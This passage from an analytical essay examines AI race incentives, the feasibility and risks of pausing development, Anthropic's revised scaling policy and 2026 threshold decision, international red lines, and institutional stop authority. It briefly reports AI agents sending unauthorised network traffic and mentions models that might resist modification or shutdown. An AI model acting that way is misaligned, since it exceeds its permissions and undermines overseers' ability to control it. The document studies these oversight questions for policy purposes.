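A catastrophe would ruin both, so the term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels when we subtract one from the other:

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

If *S* is below one half, a player prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), regardless of the damage *D* from a catastrophe. But leading has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

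Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000, *π* is 80% and the winner takes everything (*S* = 0). The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI. The prize of 100 is well inside the suicide region, which lies between the thresholds of 12.5 and 262.5.

Tan expects that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not end the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. If the accident convinced both players that *D* was 2,000, the leader's expected payoff would be −330 and the follower's −400, so leading would still be better by 70. A warning could speed up the race if each player believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. For a player that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, raising *D* from 1,000 to 2,000 increases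 the advantage of leading from 170 to 270.

The cancellation requires the risk to be the same whoever leads. Suppose a player who holds back expects the rival to deploy later, after more research, with a 90% chance of success. Following is then better by 30 when *D* is 1,000 and by 130 when it is 2,000, so a warning would slow this player down. The follower's share determines how strongly players want to lead, but it doesn't affect the cancellation. Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. In the example, the incentive to lead would remain until second place was worth about 44% of the prize, so players could still race even with a fairly generous second prize.

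Most importantly, the comparison between leading and following assumes that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If both wait, each gets zero. The next table uses the same numbers with different values of *D*, and assumes that if both race, each has an even chance of leading.

| Cost of catastrophe (*D*) | Lead | Follow | Both race | Both wait | Best response to a rival that waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
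| 100 | 50 | −20 | 15 | 0 | Race |
| 250 | 20 | −50 | −15 | 0 | Race |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | −165 | 0 | Wait |

At 100, both players are better off racing than waiting. At 250, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to wait together. At 1,000, each does best by matching its rival's choice, so an agreement to wait could hold without further punishment for breaking it.

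*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a similar result. As Tan summarises it, cooperation becomes stable when the misalignment risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this applies before a race, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate, while his own model describes a race already under way. Both results can be right, because a high shared risk gives the players a reason to stop together, though not alone. A warning shot that raised both players' estimates of *D* from 250 to 1,000 would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if it didn't produce one.

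Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, but if it is not, rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk. Carlsmith warns that a country that assumes its rival will never cooperate may make that assumption come true. He also concedes that the players may not see the risks this way. A government that considers misalignment a fantasy would put itself in the top row of the table and race even against a rival that had stopped.

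### The ability to slow down

Carlsmith argues mainly for "building the brakes", or making it possible to restrain AI development if evidence shows this is necessary. He writes that if AI would kill or disempower everyone unless its developers slowed down, then opponents of any restraint are in effect planning to die. Someone who doubts that AI will pose this danger can still want the ability to slow down, because it is an option that may never have to be used. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to preserve decision-makers' long-term options, but by making the United States more resilient without restricting the pace of AI.

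Slowing AI development is technically feasible, at least for a while, because the most advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but Carlsmith still doubts that an international pause could last for decades. He thinks a pause of at least a few years is feasible, and expects those years to be the most valuable for safety research.

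Carlsmith admits that brakes on AI development could make things worse. To be sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need a frightening amount of surveillance. A single country or coalition might have to enforce the rules with overwhelming military power, and could abuse that power. Democracies that slowed down might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He accepts that these dangers could outweigh the benefits of some kinds of restraint, even while a serious risk of misalignment remains. He still supports efforts to build brakes, but disagrees with those who would give up technical safety research to work only on a ban.

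His concessions matter to the argument from option value. A worldwide system of surveillance and enforcement may be as hard to dismantle as the technology it controls, so it is one of those precautions that also use up options. Reporting rules and inspections of large data centres would preserve less control over AI but would be much easier to abolish.

### How a pause can close options

A developer ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while without falling behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But a developer can use up its lead only once. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months. If that country spends six months on an early pause, it may have no time left when a more dangerous system needs checking.

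Chips and algorithms may also continue to improve during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and algorithms became twice as efficient every eight months, a two-year pause would leave developers with 16 × 8 = 128 times as much effective computing power as before. Both trends would probably slow if nobody could train larger models, but even a fraction of this increase would let developers skip several generations of AI. People would then have no experience with the intermediate systems, whose small failures might have warned them.

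Gan's plan depends on the same surplus, since a company with more computers can match the old pace of development and use the rest for safety. The outcome therefore depends on whether some limit on the pace remains after the pause, because a treaty that expired overnight would let companies put the whole surplus into faster development at once.

Badly designed controls can close off other options. Bostrom lists several ways a pause might backfire. Work could move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes, where fewer people can see it. Regulators could spend their time on paperwork while the real dangers grow. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another one when they need it.

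A pause may also be hard to end. In an international pause, somebody has to decide when a new system is safe enough, and Carlsmith points out that inspectors would need to see its developers' most valuable secrets. A country that suspected the inspectors of passing these secrets to its rivals would not let them in. Without an accepted way to approve new systems, the pause might collapse or turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom worries that each generation of officials could find new reasons to put off the launch. A later government could still repeal such a ban, whereas nobody could undo the creation of a misaligned superintelligence. But the delay would be irreversible for people who died in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured.

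These dangers make a late pause look better than an early one. It would use up less of a lead, and researchers would know more about the system they had to make safe. But a plan to rush to AGI and then pause assumes that people will recognise AGI in time and still be able to stop. Tan expects the pressure to deploy to be greatest at this stage. Even if both sides could monitor each other perfectly, the one behind might deploy an unsafe system as soon as it saw that its rival was about to win.

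## How can one act when the boundary is unknown?

Economists have tested in the laboratory how well people cooperate to avoid a shared disaster when they don't know exactly what would trigger it. In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that people cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they used a game with poker chips to look for the amount of uncertainty about the threshold at which cooperation collapses.

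### The threshold game

Barrett and Dannenberg divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players first announced nonbinding pledges, then chose their contributions. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it lay in some range around 150, with every value equally likely, and a computer drew the number at the end.

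Suppose a group is about to contribute enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have paid back only €0.05. If the range is ten chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by a tenth. That is an expected loss of €1.50, so it is better to contribute. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, and the player does better by holding back. Cooperation can therefore sustain itself only if

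width of the range ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*)

where *X* is each player's loss in a disaster, *c* the cost of an expensive chip and *b* what it pays back to the person who contributes it. Here the limit is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The results changed sharply on either side of it:

| Threshold | Expected loss from holding back one chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
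|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain, though one lowered its risk by 7% | 18% |

Even in the last row, each player would have ended up €10 better off if everyone had contributed every chip than if everyone had contributed only the cheap ones. But narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would not have helped the players cooperate, since 50 is still far above the limit. Research that locates a threshold more precisely may therefore not improve cooperation until it has removed most of the uncertainty.

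The exact limit doesn't apply to AI. The students decided once, for small sums, and knew the probabilities. Nobody knows the probabilities for AI, and in similar experiments not knowing them made cooperation even harder. The students' contributions also added up, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. In AI development, a single careless company might cross the boundary for everyone, however careful the others are.

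Other differences make cooperation on AI look easier. A few companies and governments that watch each other for years have more reason to keep their word than ten anonymous students. The stakes are also far higher. In the experiment, full cooperation could have sustained itself even in the widest range if the loss had been €95 instead of €15. But high stakes restrain only companies that believe in them. In AI development, as in the experiment, the vaguer the boundary, the less any single step seems to matter.

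### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A developer acting alone faces a similar choice. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 on some scale of capability, nobody notices when they cross it, and each step of progress is worth 1 unit. A developer that stops at 100 is safe but gives up, on average, 50 steps that would also have been safe. Each step beyond 100 gains 1 unit and adds a 1% chance of permanent loss. Stopping at 150 as a compromise is then never the best plan, because it is best to stop at 100 if the loss is greater than 100 units and to continue through the whole range if it is smaller.

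The loss from stopping too early depends on how early the stop is, and people can reduce it by starting again. Suppose a developer stops fifty steps before the boundary, and each step not taken loses one unit of value. If a pause that loses 10 units reveals where the boundary is, the developer can then take the remaining safe steps, which reduces the total loss from 50 units to 10. Stopping too late causes the same loss whether the developer is one step late or fifty, and no later discovery reduces it.

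When people stop before a point of no return, they can rarely prove that they would otherwise have crossed it. Successful precautions may therefore look like false alarms afterwards.

### Thresholds with a promise attached

Companies can decide in advance what they will do when their models reach a certain ability, before the money and excitement of a new model influence the decision. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records what happened to the commitments after that:

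| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching the threshold for autonomous replication now leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic also drops tests specified in advance and a fixed safety margin, and adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits the AI research threshold in two and gives up its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching it |
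| May 2025 | The security standard for its current safeguards no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy and separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| July 2026 | It revises the AI research threshold again and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" |

According to Anthropic, the July version was still current on 2 December 2026. Some of these changes corrected thresholds that were too low, but the February 2026 rewrite changed what the policy promised. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as tying each level of capability to the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the recommended safeguards unilaterally, because if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections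 would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay under two conditions. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own case matches theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

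Other developers have revised their frameworks too. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them, modify them or shut them down.

The blogger thezvi, one critic of Anthropic's rewrite, thinks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he prefers an open retreat to a silent one. The person who led the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding itself. Both accounts imply that a company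 can abandon a voluntary threshold, and that it has the strongest reason to do so just when the threshold is about to become hard to keep.

### A threshold reached in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has since been tested. The company considers the threshold reached if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation and with signs of further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so models that used to improve ninefold in a year would now have to improve 81-fold.

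In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, reads the public evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

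On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that expectations matter because, by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic had admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

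Reaching the threshold did not trigger a general halt, but the policy does call for stronger security, records of all critical AI development, assessments of the models' alignment and an outside review. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors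 did not react badly to this particular delay.

Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. A waiting period would give people time to examine a model before it influences its successors, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will finish the examination.

### When the measure and the boundary come apart

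The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter for safety. Anthropic chose a doubling to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, while a point of no return depends on whether people can still find and correct faults. The pace of research is a measurable proxy for that ability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that corrections stop working once capability is four times as high as the quality of oversight. A company expects oversight to reach 50, so it promises to stop when capability reaches 100. If oversight reaches 50, the boundary is at 200 and the company stops before reaching it. If oversight reaches only 20, the boundary is at 80, and the company crosses it without breaking its promise.

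Under one of Anthropic's July revisions, steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This makes sense for a measure of runaway acceleration. But a company in that position might have handed most of its research to AI systems that nobody could check, and its measure of progress would not show this. The measure could also raise a false alarm if progress doubled while methods of checking improved even faster.

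Better thresholds would therefore take account of oversight as well as capability. For example, a company could plant faults and record how many its reviewers find. These tests would still be proxies, since a dangerous system may have faults that nobody thinks to plant. A safety margin helps with errors of a known size, but not if the company is measuring the wrong thing.

### International red lines

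Governments could also agree on limits that no developer may cross, whatever it thinks of the risk. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its examples included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

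Red lines offer a way around the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. If governments agree on a line well short of any likely boundary, everyone knows exactly where it is. But crossing this line does not by itself cause a disaster, so governments have to penalize those who cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which has protected the ozone layer and used trade restrictions to enforce its terms.

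The steps taken so far are more modest. According to Quartz, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still treats coordination with China as a future goal, but welcomes a new hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't forbid anything, though it may help governments notice that someone has crossed a line.

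Verification is the main obstacle. Anthropic itself warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than they can tell whether the AI systems inside are designing their successors. If governments regulate only what inspectors can see, they may end up relying on another poor proxy. Some critics also doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not consider the proposal a genuine call to slow down.

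### People who can say no

A switch is useless if nobody has the authority to use it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish technical control, which is whether a system can be stopped, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. They propose three measures:

- A named person takes responsibility for each important decision. The record shows who objected beforehand and whether anyone could still reverse the decision.
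- An independent supervisor inside each laboratory can halt certain actions, such as very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.
- Each laboratory publishes how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for what the team must finish before the next step.

Comparing building and checking times gives only a warning sign, since a review's speed does not determine its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned about "review debt", the unresolved findings that a company carries from one model to the next. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. During those two months, people had part of the information they needed but no reason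 to use their authority.

Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but compare it unfavourably with bank supervision, where the bank cannot stop paying its supervisor and the supervisor can order the bank to act. They found no laboratory that had described an outsider with the power to stop anything. They suggest that companies pay supervisors through a common fund, so that no laboratory pays its own inspectors. But even formal powers can go unused. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest powers.

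For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds which powers, a step any company could take alone. In support, they examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people remember the rules that grew into institutions and forget most of those that came to nothing. Publication also cannot remove the pressure from rivals. A supervisor who can stop one laboratory will hesitate to do so if another is about to take the same step, and if a contract gives the supervisor this power, the company can cancel it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would eventually need a law.

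They would also give every AI agent an owner, a written purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. In one survey, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though this figure is only a rough indication because the survey was for a company that sells control tools. An expiry date would at least stop forgotten agents.

### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* applies the same idea to laws and institutions. Major new ones would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. MacAskill wants this most for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems, the ownership of resources in space and the control of a project to build AGI. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

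The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, started with interim agreements. They began to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Governments that disagree about how to control AI might likewise accept a five-year arrangement even if they would reject a permanent one.

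Twenty years may be far too long if AI speeds up events. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers have done a certain amount of work. The law would then expire sooner if AI development sped up, but governments would have to measure the world's computing, and a legislature might have to renew its laws faster than it could debate them.

The main objection to expiry dates is that they remove good rules as easily as bad ones. Their effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. An autonomous system stops when its licence expires, but when a ban on such systems expires, companies may build them, so opponents of the ban need only block a vote to renew it. It therefore seems better to let permissions for risky steps expire automatically, and to review protections regularly but keep them in force if a review is late. Either way, the expiry or review date has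 to come while other people can still enforce it.

MacAskill hopes to keep options open in several ways, including commitments that expire. One country or company could turn a brief lead in space into permanent dominance, because the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. He suggests limits on claiming space resources, which might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's. To prevent coups, he would require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. He would also have armed forces buy their AI from several suppliers. Countries could slow an explosion in AI-driven industry by agreeing on how many chips or power stations to build each year.

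Some of these proposals conflict, because a lead long enough to let one country or international project slow down safely could also let it rule everyone else. MacAskill therefore prefers versions that divide power within the leading country or among a coalition of democracies, or a fully global project. These safeguards would make it harder for one group to close off everyone's options, but they would also give more people a say in whether to stop, which might delay stopping in an emergency. MacAskill presents the whole list as ideas for further research and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.
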